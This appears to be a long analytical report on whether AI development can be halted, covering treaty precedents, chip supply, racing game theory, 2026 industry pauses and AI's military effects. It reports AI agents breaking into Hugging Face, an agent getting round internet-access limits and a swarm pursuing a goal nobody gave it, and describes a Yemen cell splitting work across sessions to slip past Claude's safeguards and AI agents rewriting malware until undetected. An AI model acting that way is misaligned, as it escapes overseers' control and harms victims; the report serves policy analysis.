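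The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, worked by replacement. Manufacturers still made refrigerators and spray cans but switched to other chemicals, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Some producers still knew how to make CFC-11 and found it profitable, but the gas could be detected in the air thousands of kilometres away. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

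Many countries banned cloning to produce a human baby before the practice was adopted, and no one has verifiably done it. The method produced Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, who was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Laboratories have continued to clone animals, including monkeys in 2018, so the relevant skill has still grown. People have held back from cloning humans partly because few want a cloned child and the procedure would be dangerous.

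Low demand also made it easier for South Africa to give up its bombs. According to Kelley, the army was reluctant to embrace them and the programme had little purpose. Of the five technologies, only the ozone-depleting chemicals were as useful to as many people as AI is, and they had substitutes.

### Where AI know-how is kept

The AI know-how published in papers and code is about as permanent as any human knowledge. Copies of the main papers and training programs are on millions of computers, so only a catastrophe that destroyed much else could erase them all.

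Model weights have no close equivalent among nuclear weapons. A copy of Kimi K3's weights is the model itself, identical to the original, while a bomb design still has to be built. Nuclear weapons built to the same design differ because materials vary and suppliers change. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore had to judge 150 to 200 reports of scratched or otherwise imperfect parts every month for each weapon system. Weapons also corrode and decay in storage. A file can become corrupted too, but its owner can compare it with another copy and replace it.

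A model's weights also preserve some human skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi considered tacit knowledge a major barrier to artificial intelligence, because programmers cannot write down rules that experts cannot state. Language models avoid part of this barrier by learning from examples. A model that can write and correct training software contains some of its makers' knowledge, which remains available after they retire.

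The rest is in the heads of engineers at a few firms, who know which data to mix, which small experiments to trust and when a training run is going wrong. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others, which gives a rough idea of how much this knowledge and other company secrets matter. If methods improve sixfold a year, a 61-fold disadvantage amounts to about 2.3 years of progress. Losing the best teams might therefore set the field back by a couple of years, or longer if the yearly improvement depends on those teams.

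A long pause in large training runs could erode engineers' skill even if they stayed in their jobs. The United States stopped nuclear testing for three years from 1958, and interviewees told MacKenzie and Spinardi that weapons staff came to trust their computer predictions too much. A later test showed that they had severely underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. Engineers limited to small models might make similar mistakes with large ones, because some training methods work differently at scale.

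Chip manufacture has the most in common with nuclear weapons because it needs rare materials, very expensive plants and skills that are hard to write down. Intel found it so difficult to reproduce good results at a new site that it adopted a policy called "Copy Exactly", under which new factories duplicate even details with no known effect. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the lithography machines used for the finest patterns, and turning the idea into a production tool took about two decades. This concentration makes chips attractive to governments that want to control AI.

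### If every advanced chip factory closed

If every factory able to make chips at the 7-nanometre level or finer closed permanently tomorrow, production of the processors used in nearly all current AI data centres would stop. Older factories could still make many of the other parts that servers need.

Meta's technical report on Llama 3 provides a failure rate. During 54 days of training on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty processors and 72 from their memory. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, the annual loss would be about 9 percent:

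220 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.09

The rate of permanent failure was probably lower, since operators can fix some faults with a restart or a repair. But chips may fail more often as they age. Large cloud companies write off their servers over five or six years, a period that reflects falling commercial value as well as wear. The Titan supercomputer in Tennessee ran its 18,688 graphics processors for almost seven years, although many needed replacing.

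| Assumption | Chips left after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent fail each year | 86% | 74% |
| 9 percent fail each year | 62% | 39% |
| 9 percent a year for six years, then 18 percent | 62% | 26% |
| Every chip fails at the age of six | 50% | 0% |

The last row assumes the stock had been doubling every year, so half the chips were less than a year old when the factories closed. It is probably too pessimistic, and the two middle rows are more plausible. Companies retire working chips mainly because newer ones do more with the same electricity. If no newer chips were on sale, companies would repair the old ones and strip broken servers for parts.

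On those assumptions, developers could still train large models after ten years. A run that takes 100 days on 100,000 chips today would take about 160 days on the 62,000 left after five years, and between 260 and 390 days on those left after ten. Better methods would shorten these times, and a gain of about 10 percent a year would offset a 9 percent annual loss of chips. Recent estimates put the gain at threefold a year or more. Progress would surely slow once researchers had fewer chips for experiments, but even if the gain fell to 1.2-fold, the chips left after ten years could do 1.6 to 2.4 times the work of today's stock. The best models would therefore probably still improve, though far more slowly than they do now, with training compute growing fivefold a year.

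Running existing models would be easier still. If only 26 percent of a hypothetical stock of five million chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, survived for ten years, 1.3 million would remain. At twelve chips per copy, they could hold more than 100,000 copies of Kimi K3. That would be plenty for governments, large companies and criminals, but it might not meet ordinary demand. Prices would rise, and many firms would have to give up uses that depend on cheap tokens. The closure would reduce adoption much sooner than it removed the capability.

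Older factories would also provide a fallback. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chips, which were made with a 12-nanometre process that the closure would not affect. New chips of that kind would use much more electricity for the same work, but AI would still be well above its 2020 level because training methods have improved greatly since then.

Reopening the advanced chip factories after ten years would be slow, especially if their machines had been scrapped and their engineers had moved to other work. But the new teams would know that such chips are possible and could use the surviving AI models to help them. The older factories would also have kept many of the basic skills in practice. A gap of two generations would be much more damaging.

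### What can be unlearned

History supports the premise that people cannot unlearn know-how, at least when it is written down. No treaty or government erased the science in any of the five cases. South Africa shredded its nuclear weapons records, but the physics remained in university libraries. The premise is weaker for practical skill. The nuclear evidence suggests that skill fades and takes years to rebuild, though no country has yet given up the bomb for two generations and then tried to make it again.

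AI differs from all five cases because a finished model is a file that people can copy perfectly and use without understanding how it was made. Dismantling a bomb or burning a stock of nerve agent leaves a government with fewer weapons to worry about, but deleting one copy of K3 changes almost nothing. Only the skill of making advanced chips could really be lost, and even then existing chips would remain usable for years.

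## Why rival states and firms keep building and using AI

The usual reason for expecting AI developers to carry on is competition. A state or company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, so none of them stops, even if all would prefer that everybody did. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an August 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon, makes this argument: "Unilateral disarmament does not work." Even if that is true, rivals might still be able to stop together. That depends largely on what each would gain by racing while the other holds back.

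### When racing is the better choice

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing to build more capable AI. The numbers show how much each values the outcome, with A's value first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to race to build AI or hold back, and each ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If A expects B to hold back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If A expects B to race, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each side does better by breaking it.

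Now suppose racing also endangers the racer, perhaps because a rushed system could get out of its owner's control, and that the danger cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A races | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

A still does better by racing if B races, but it now does better by restraining if B restrains. Mutual restraint is therefore stable once each side trusts the other. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, to A. Racing is worth 2 whatever B does, so A should restrain if p is above one half.

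A needs more trust in B when the danger is smaller. If a lone racer gets 2.5, A must be at least two-thirds sure that B will show restraint, and as that payoff approaches 3, A must be nearly certain. Trust is also harder with more rivals. If any one of four rivals could break the bargain, and each is independently 80 percent likely to show restraint, the chance that all four do is only 41 percent.

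In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) models the danger as falling on both sides. In her example, building AI costs a player one unit, and a lone builder takes ten units from the other player. But if either player builds, the AI may destroy everything both own, which is worth ten units to each. With a 50 percent chance of destruction, a lone builder expects to lose 1 unit, two builders expect to lose 6 each, and a player who abstains while the other builds loses 10. Each player then does best by matching the other's choice, as in the second table.

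Grace's payoffs imply that building is always better if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent, and abstaining is always better above 90 percent. She stresses that she made the numbers up, so these thresholds are not estimates for real AI. But the example shows that people who disagree about whether AI is an arms race may actually be disagreeing about how dangerous it is. It also shows how one player who is confident that the danger is low can restart a race. If player A puts the chance of destruction at 60 percent and player B puts it at 5 percent, B will build whatever A does, and A, knowing this, does better by building too.

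Ordinary use of AI often involves no dilemma. Two accountancy firms that both adopt a useful model may both be better off than if neither had, so they have no reason to want mutual restraint. Rivals have reason to want it mainly when the work is dangerous or only moves customers or territory from one to another.

### How a race affects safety

Rivals can also keep going with fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others,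 where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the team gains εse/µ. But it wins one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

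s = µ/(en)

or, if that comes to more than 1, when the team takes every precaution. More teams and more enmity both lower s. A high µ raises it, because differences in skill then decide the race and skimping on safety gains little.

The researchers also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the probability of disaster from their formulas when µ is 2.

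| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous here because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Adding teams generally increases the risk, but it can reduce the risk slightly when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With µ at 4 and e at 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent for two teams and 4.0 percent for five.

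Real AI developers are close to the right-hand column, since public benchmarks show how far apart they are. Secrecy might help, but mutual restraint depends on trust, which Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can undermine. Rivals could keep their capabilities secret and still build trust by letting an inspector confirm that they are following their safety rules, without publishing what their next models can do.

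The model assumes that the race ends at a single finish line. In 2026 the companies behind the leader were still selling models and catching up within months, which is closer to a low value of e. A government that expects AI to decide a war would behave as if e were high. The model also counts only a team's own precautions. In one of Grace's models, one side's safety research gives the other side half the benefit, and a player facing an all-out racer does best to put everything into safety, even if that means certain loss. This is true even though a careless AI in that model has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom. Grace doubts that her models are very good, but they make it harder to assume that racing is the realistic choice.

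### Whether competition leaves any choice

Competition can make a technology seem to drive history by itself. When some shipping companies switch to steam, the others can choose to keep using sail, but those that do go out of business. Someone who looks at the industry fifty years later sees only steamships and may conclude that nobody had a choice. War can likewise eliminate states that don't adopt a technology their rivals use. The effect should be strongest where rivalry is intense and the technology gives a large advantage, and much weaker elsewhere, so whether AI is inevitable depends partly on how hard its users compete.

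Grace argues that people overestimate this pressure. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939. She also lists nuclear energy, fracking and genetically modified food as valuable technologies that caution has slowed. Countries with different cultures often became cautious about the same things without signing a treaty, because their people had similar worries or copied one another's norms.

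These cases are good evidence against the idea that people always pursue profitable technologies, but weaker evidence about an arms race, since a country without a strep vaccine doesn't fear conquest by one that has it. Grace's best reply is human genetic modification, which might make a country more competitive but hardly anyone pursues. However, its benefits would take decades to arrive, while an AI company can see a rival's new model within days. Far more of her examples show delay than a permanent stop, though she thinks people are too quick to dismiss a temporary delay as worthless.

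### Restraint in 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate stop, and the letter was not binding on any company.

OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios report that the company suspended product-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests. It halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September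 OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, after an agent got round limits on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

The competition premise, read strictly, implies that a company in a close race would not pause. But each company paused only part of its work, after an accident of its own, and the August pauses ended within weeks. A company also has selfish reasons to avoid another break-in. The pauses therefore fit the second table better than the first, because the danger to the company itself had made racing less attractive. They are not evidence that the companies trusted one another, and competitors did not wait. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 by early December.

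Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to turn separate pauses into a common policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because a swarm of agents had pursued a goal nobody gave them in the Hugging Face attack. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet. He argues that spending an extra year or two studying current models could greatly reduce the danger.

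His plan has three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that others can check their promises.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it committed to do so. Sam Altman promised the same access at OpenAI. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse for a time, but it does little to slow the race to develop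 new models, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, did not agree to slow down. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The same commentary quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep America dominant. That suspicion had some basis, since Amodei wanted any slowdown to keep China from overtaking the United States and backed restrictions on China's supply of advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A country that expects an agreement to keep it in second place has little reason to value mutual restraint at 3.

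Both governments did take smaller steps. In late September the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI. Trump and the heads of six American technology companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The Chinese developers did not sign it. Neither arrangement limits how fast anyone may train a more capable model. The hotline could still matter in the second game, where a little more trust can change the best choice.

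By November, Amodei was asking for laws. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a framework that includes audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. He still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, its benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the worry about authoritarian states seems to concern only a pause by Americans. Amodei doesn't say whether he would want a pause that included everyone, and if he wouldn't, competition isn't his main reason for continuing.

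Embedded evaluators were supposed to let rivals trust one another. Anthropic has begun working with them, but Mowshowitz reports that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they were promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Commercial rivalry is therefore making the evaluators less effective as a source of trust.

In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) regards such efforts between states as close to hopeless. He argues that restraint needs universal compliance, which nobody can reliably verify because software and training data are easy to hide or falsify. This is persuasive for small models and the drones that run them, but less so for the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of chips in buildings that are hard to conceal. Whether compliance has to be universal also depends on the payoffs. In the first table, a state would not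 hold back even if it knew for certain that its rival was doing so, so restraint would require a penalty for cheating as well as verification. In the second, a state can reasonably hold back even if it is only moderately confident that its rival will too.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, disputes the premise on different grounds. He thinks that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, that the companies are racing for market share and investors' money, and that regulation can redirect them. If he is right, a single government could change the incentives of every company under its jurisdiction, for example by fining any company that keeps racing when the others slow down. He also points out that Anthropic was winning when its chief executive proposed a slower race. This gives the companies behind it a reason to suspect the proposal, even if it was sincere.

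### Why stopping gets more expensive

Rivalry gives developers a reason to keep building AI, and dependence on it makes stopping hard even if the rivalry ends. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society could change it easily but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and other technologies have adjusted to it so much that change is slow and expensive. Amodei's reason for dismissing a pause in 2023 reflects the first half of this dilemma, since researchers could not yet learn from that year's models what to fix.

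Past investment makes AI more expensive to abandon, so continuing to use it can make sense even when adopting it was a mistake. Suppose a hospital can read a scan by hand for $15, or with AI for $20, of which $12 pays for installing the system and $8 for running it. Installing the system would be foolish. But if the hospital has already done so and can't get its money back, reading the next scan with AI costs only $8, which is $7 less than reading it by hand. If the hospital has also dismissed the staff who read scans, and hiring and training new ones would add $5 per scan, the difference grows to $12.

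The economist Brian Arthur showed how users can also lock one another into a technology. In his model, from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), people choose between two technologies, and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose some users prefer technology B by 10 points, but every existing user adds one point to a technology's value. Once technology A is more than 10 users ahead, even those who prefer B choose A, and its lead can only grow. Early accidents can decide which technology gains that lead. With AI, the extra value might come from software that other firms have built around a model, or from workers who already know how to use it. Arthur's result is about which of two technologies wins, so it better explains why people might get stuck with a particular kind of AI than why they could not do without AI.

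There is little evidence of what happens when people lose access to AI. Italy's data protection authority blocked OpenAI's ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools to bypass the block rose at the same time, so the recovery may be due as much to programmers evading the block as to their adapting to it. Few firms had built their work around AI by then, so the loss would probably be larger today. The American order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for almost three weeks in June 2026 came when AI use was much heavier, but customers could switch to other companies' models. Both cases measure dependence on particular products,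 because nobody has yet lost access to all AI products at once.

Some direct evidence suggests that doctors can lose skill after they start using AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one growth of a type that can become cancerous 28.4 percent of the time before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, and other changes, such as a heavier workload, could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a hospital that gave up AI would miss more growths for a while, though its doctors could presumably regain the skill with practice.

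Most of this dependence is on existing models, but investors depend on new ones. Anthropic has confidentially filed draft papers for a possible public share sale, and xAI has raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. People who invest on that scale expect growth, and a company that agreed to a long pause would have to explain where that growth would come from.

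## What the spread of AI does to military power

Governments that fear falling behind in AI mostly fear losing national power, the ability to get other states to do what they want. Power is relative, so if two hostile armies both download Kimi K3 and plan somewhat better as a result, neither gains an advantage over the other. AI changes the balance of power only if some states or armed groups can benefit more from it than others.

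### How to measure national power

The simplest measures of power add up what a country has, such as people, output, soldiers and ships. *Measuring national power in the postindustrial age* (Tellis et al., 2000), a RAND study, examined whether such counts mislead once knowledge matters more than heavy industry. It proposed also looking at how effectively a state turns its resources into forces that can fight.

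In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley objects to gross figures such as population and gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) because they leave out what a country must spend on itself. A large population produces a lot, but it also needs food, health care and policing. Beckley subtracts a country's liabilities from its assets, and he roughly approximates the result by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. If two countries each produce $10 trillion a year, but one has 100 million people and the other a billion, the smaller country scores ten times higher because its output per person is ten times higher. The measure is too crude to take the factor of ten literally, but it explains why Beckley thinks China is weaker than its size suggests.

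Measuring a state's net resources, meaning what is left after subtracting what it uses up, also helps in judging how AI affects its power. A large fleet of AI-guided drones is an asset, but its owner has to protect the factories, data centres and power lines the fleet depends on. AI agents could do work without adding to the number of people a state must feed, though they need chips and electricity.

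### Which armed forces can adopt an innovation

Getting hold of a weapon is easier than reorganising an army around it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz built his adoption-capacity theory on this difference in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that adopting a military innovation takes money and may also require an organisation to change how it trains, promotes and fights. Some countries therefore fail to adopt an innovation because they can't afford it, and others, including some rich ones, fail because their militaries are too rigid to change.

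Few navies mastered aircraft carriers, because they were very expensive and admirals had to accept that battleships no longer decided wars, so the American lead lasted for decades. Suicide bombing costs little, and new militant groups adopted it quickly, though some older groups with settled methods never did. Innovations that require a lot of money and organisational change therefore tend to favour established powers that can reform, while cheap and simple ones tend to help weaker actors. In a 2018 article on AI, Horowitz added that much depends on who develops the technology, because commercial inventions spread faster than those that only armies develop.

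The table applies the theory to four military uses of AI. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Use | Money needed | Organisational change needed | Likely to gain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and planning | Little for public data, a lot for satellites and secret networks | High | Large, well-run armed forces |
| Autonomous weapons | Little per drone, a lot for a long war | Moderate | Weaker forces at first, later states with big factories |
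| Cyber operations | Little | Low | Weaker states and small groups |
| Weapons design and production | Little for software, a lot for materials and testing | Low for design, high for production | Anyone who already has engineers and workshops |

### Intelligence and planning

The United States has reportedly used a commercial language model in two operations. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report that special forces used Claude in capturing Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, and that the mission included AI-enabled targeting for bombing several sites in Caracas. Anthropic's rules forbid using Claude to facilitate violence, and the company said it could not comment on any specific operation. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, then used Claude during strikes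 on Iran to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, according to Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

Anthropic had been asking for guarantees that the government would not use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Only hours before the strikes, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, but the Pentagon had built it so deeply into its systems that removing it would take months. The Soufan Center (2026) mentions a six-month phase-out.

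These reports fit Horowitz's theory, since a rich and well-staffed force adopted the technology early. But they give little evidence of how much the technology helped, because Olson also relies on the Wall Street Journal, the Pentagon has not published details of what Claude did, and the United States had far stronger forces than either opponent.

Weaker actors can now do part of the same work. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested whether models could find people from scattered traces. In one test, models had to work out which accounts in a set of invented social media posts belonged to the same person. The typical case was about 37,000 words long, which would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview produced its full assessment in about 11 minutes. Kimi K3 did about as well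 as the best models on the easier cases but fell behind when people covered their tracks.

In other tests, models had to work out where real photographs were taken, use a week of people's posts to guess where they lived, and write software that steers a simulated drone into a car.

| Test | Best Claude model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in locating a photograph | 37 km | 385 km |
| Typical error in locating a person's home from posts | 20 km | 26 km |
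| Drone hits on a parked, brightly coloured car | 80% | 15% |
| Drone hits on the same car in motion | 47% | 1.6% |

K3, an open-weight model, is far behind the best closed model in engineering and in working out where photographs were taken, and nearly level with it at drawing conclusions from text. So open weights have already spread some intelligence skills widely. But the tests mostly concern people in cities, and Anthropic acknowledges that they don't show whether a model could find a hidden unit on a battlefield in time to strike it.

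Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an actor linked to Iran that had Claude compile targeting handbooks on US naval forces in the region, using public sources such as the captions on military photographs and the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast. A state with few satellites can do this cheaply. The handbooks would probably lose value in a war, when a navy can switch off its transponders and stop publishing photographs.

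### Autonomous weapons in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine use small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into a target by watching video from an onboard camera. Jamming often breaks the video link in the last few hundred metres. With current Ukrainian models, the pilot can mark the target before the link breaks, and onboard software flies the drone the rest of the way.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. An army would then need fewer than two drones per hit instead of five to ten. The estimate does not come from a controlled trial, and the improvement may be smaller against camouflaged or fast-moving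 targets. Russia and Ukraine also avoid jamming without AI, by flying drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them instead of a radio link.

Cheap drones helped Ukraine, the weaker side, hold off a larger army, as the theory predicts. But Russia adopted the same methods, and both countries began building millions of drones a year. That takes factories, imported parts and a lot of money, so a militia can copy a Ukrainian drone much more easily than it can match Ukraine's output. The advantage of using cheap drones therefore shrinks as a war goes on.

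A small team can now use AI to write much of the software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic reports that a group of Russia-based freelancers used Claude to develop such a swarm in 2026. They designed it to select targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision, and they trained its vision software on combat footage from Ukraine. The group claimed to have state funding, but Anthropic thinks it was not a state body. Before Anthropic banned them, the freelancers had tested the system in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. This shows that a few people can attempt such a project, but there is no evidence that the swarm ever flew.

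Anthropic's simulated tests suggest that such software is still hard to get right. Each model had twelve launches to improve its code, with feedback like that a human engineer would get from a test flight. When a moving car's colour blended into the surroundings, Claude Opus 5, the best model at this task, hit it in only 8 percent of launches. None of the models could consistently hit a car that was camouflaged, taking evasive action or surrounded by decoys, all of which are common in war.

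### Cyber operations

AI should help weaker actors most in hacking, which needs no factory and only a small staff. Anthropic found a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy who had each kept up campaigns against many victims. It judges that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That estimate is the company's own and is based on cases it selected as the most notable.

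A Russian state espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. Attackers normally lose time when their malware is detected, but this group could recover almost automatically. It also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, which may have helped Russia with its own drones.

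The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack gives a more controlled comparison. Kimi K3 completed it in only one of ten attempts and on average got much less far than the leading American models. If one in ten is K3's true success rate, a criminal who tries 20 similar networks has an 88 percent chance of breaking into at least one. But an air force that needs to disable a particular radar network on a particular night cannot use a tool that fails nine times out of ten, and a military network would also have staff trying to expel the intruder. Open models are therefore more useful for extortion and harassment than for attacks that have to support a military operation, where the leading states keep a larger advantage.

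### The Yemen weapons cell

The clearest case of a weaker actor using AI to design weapons comes from northern Yemen. Anthropic reports that a cell there used Claude in place of human software engineers to work on a guided rocket and longer-range missiles. Its members hid the software's purpose and split the work into many sessions so that no single session would reveal it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but not all.

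The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the cell's members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded an operational weapon. But by the time it banned their accounts, they had built simulation software that runs without Claude, so they could keep using it after the ban. The National identifies the group as the Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, but Anthropic's account does not name them.

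This was only one failed test, and many successful missile programmes began with failures. The case is better evidence of which obstacles AI removes. Claude could supply engineering labour, which had been scarce, but the cell still had to obtain parts, build the rocket and test it outdoors. Anthropic found that the people involved in four such projects, in Yemen, Russia and China, already had expertise and access to hardware. One of the Chinese users had Claude draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system, apparently for a defence manufacturer. A manufacturer that supplies a navy can turn such a document into a weapon much more easily than a cell in Yemen can.

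### When more effort helps the attacker

If both sides in a conflict get better tools, the result depends on whether the tools help attackers or defenders more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that which side benefits more can change as the tools improve. Their cyber example is zero-days, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not.

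Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and fixes D. If the two sides search independently, the defender has missed a share (N − D)/N of the attacker's discoveries. The number of flaws the attacker can expect to use is therefore

S = A × (N − D)/N

The table assumes a system with 100 flaws and two equally capable sides. Unlike the original model, the last column also assumes that one-fifth of the defender's fixes never take effect because users don't install them.

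| Flaws found by each side | Usable if every fix takes effect | Usable if one-fifth of fixes do not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 |
| 75 | 19 | 30 |
| 90 | 9 | 25 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 |

When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so better tools help the attacker. Once both sides find most of the flaws, the defender has usually already fixed the ones the attacker finds, so better tools help the defender. If every fix takes effect, the attacker eventually has no flaws left to exploit. If users don't install some fixes, the attacker still eventually loses ground but remains better off than at the start.

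If both sides use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same software flaws, which favours the defender. But programmers keep adding new flaws, so the defender has to find them faster than they appear. Nobody knows how many flaws a large system contains, so it is hard to tell whether AI has begun to favour defence.

With missiles, by contrast, the attacker gains when both sides have more. If a defender fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting, about 9 percent of the missiles get through. That is roughly one missile out of 10, but 90 out of 1,000, and a ship that could survive one hit would not survive 90. The defender cannot solve this by adding ever more interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, so a large enough swarm might leave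 no gaps, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call plausible but far from certain.

A moderate advantage for attackers can be worse for everyone than a large one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that decide how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much easier than attack, because small arsenals are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need large arsenals to deter each other and any war is a big one. If attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less damaging.

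*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, a forum post, doubts that any technology inherently favours attack or defence. It argues that the effect depends largely on politics, and that even a defensive weapon such as an anti-missile system can be destabilising. A state that can stop its rival's missiles no longer has to fear retaliation, which gives the rival a reason to strike before the system is ready.

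### A level field or a decisive lead

AI could spread military power more widely or concentrate it in one state. The case for wider spread is that weapons are cheap and that, if open models match the best closed ones after about six months, a weaker state does not have to wait long for any given ability. Evidence from Ukraine and Yemen shows that weaker forces will use what they can get.

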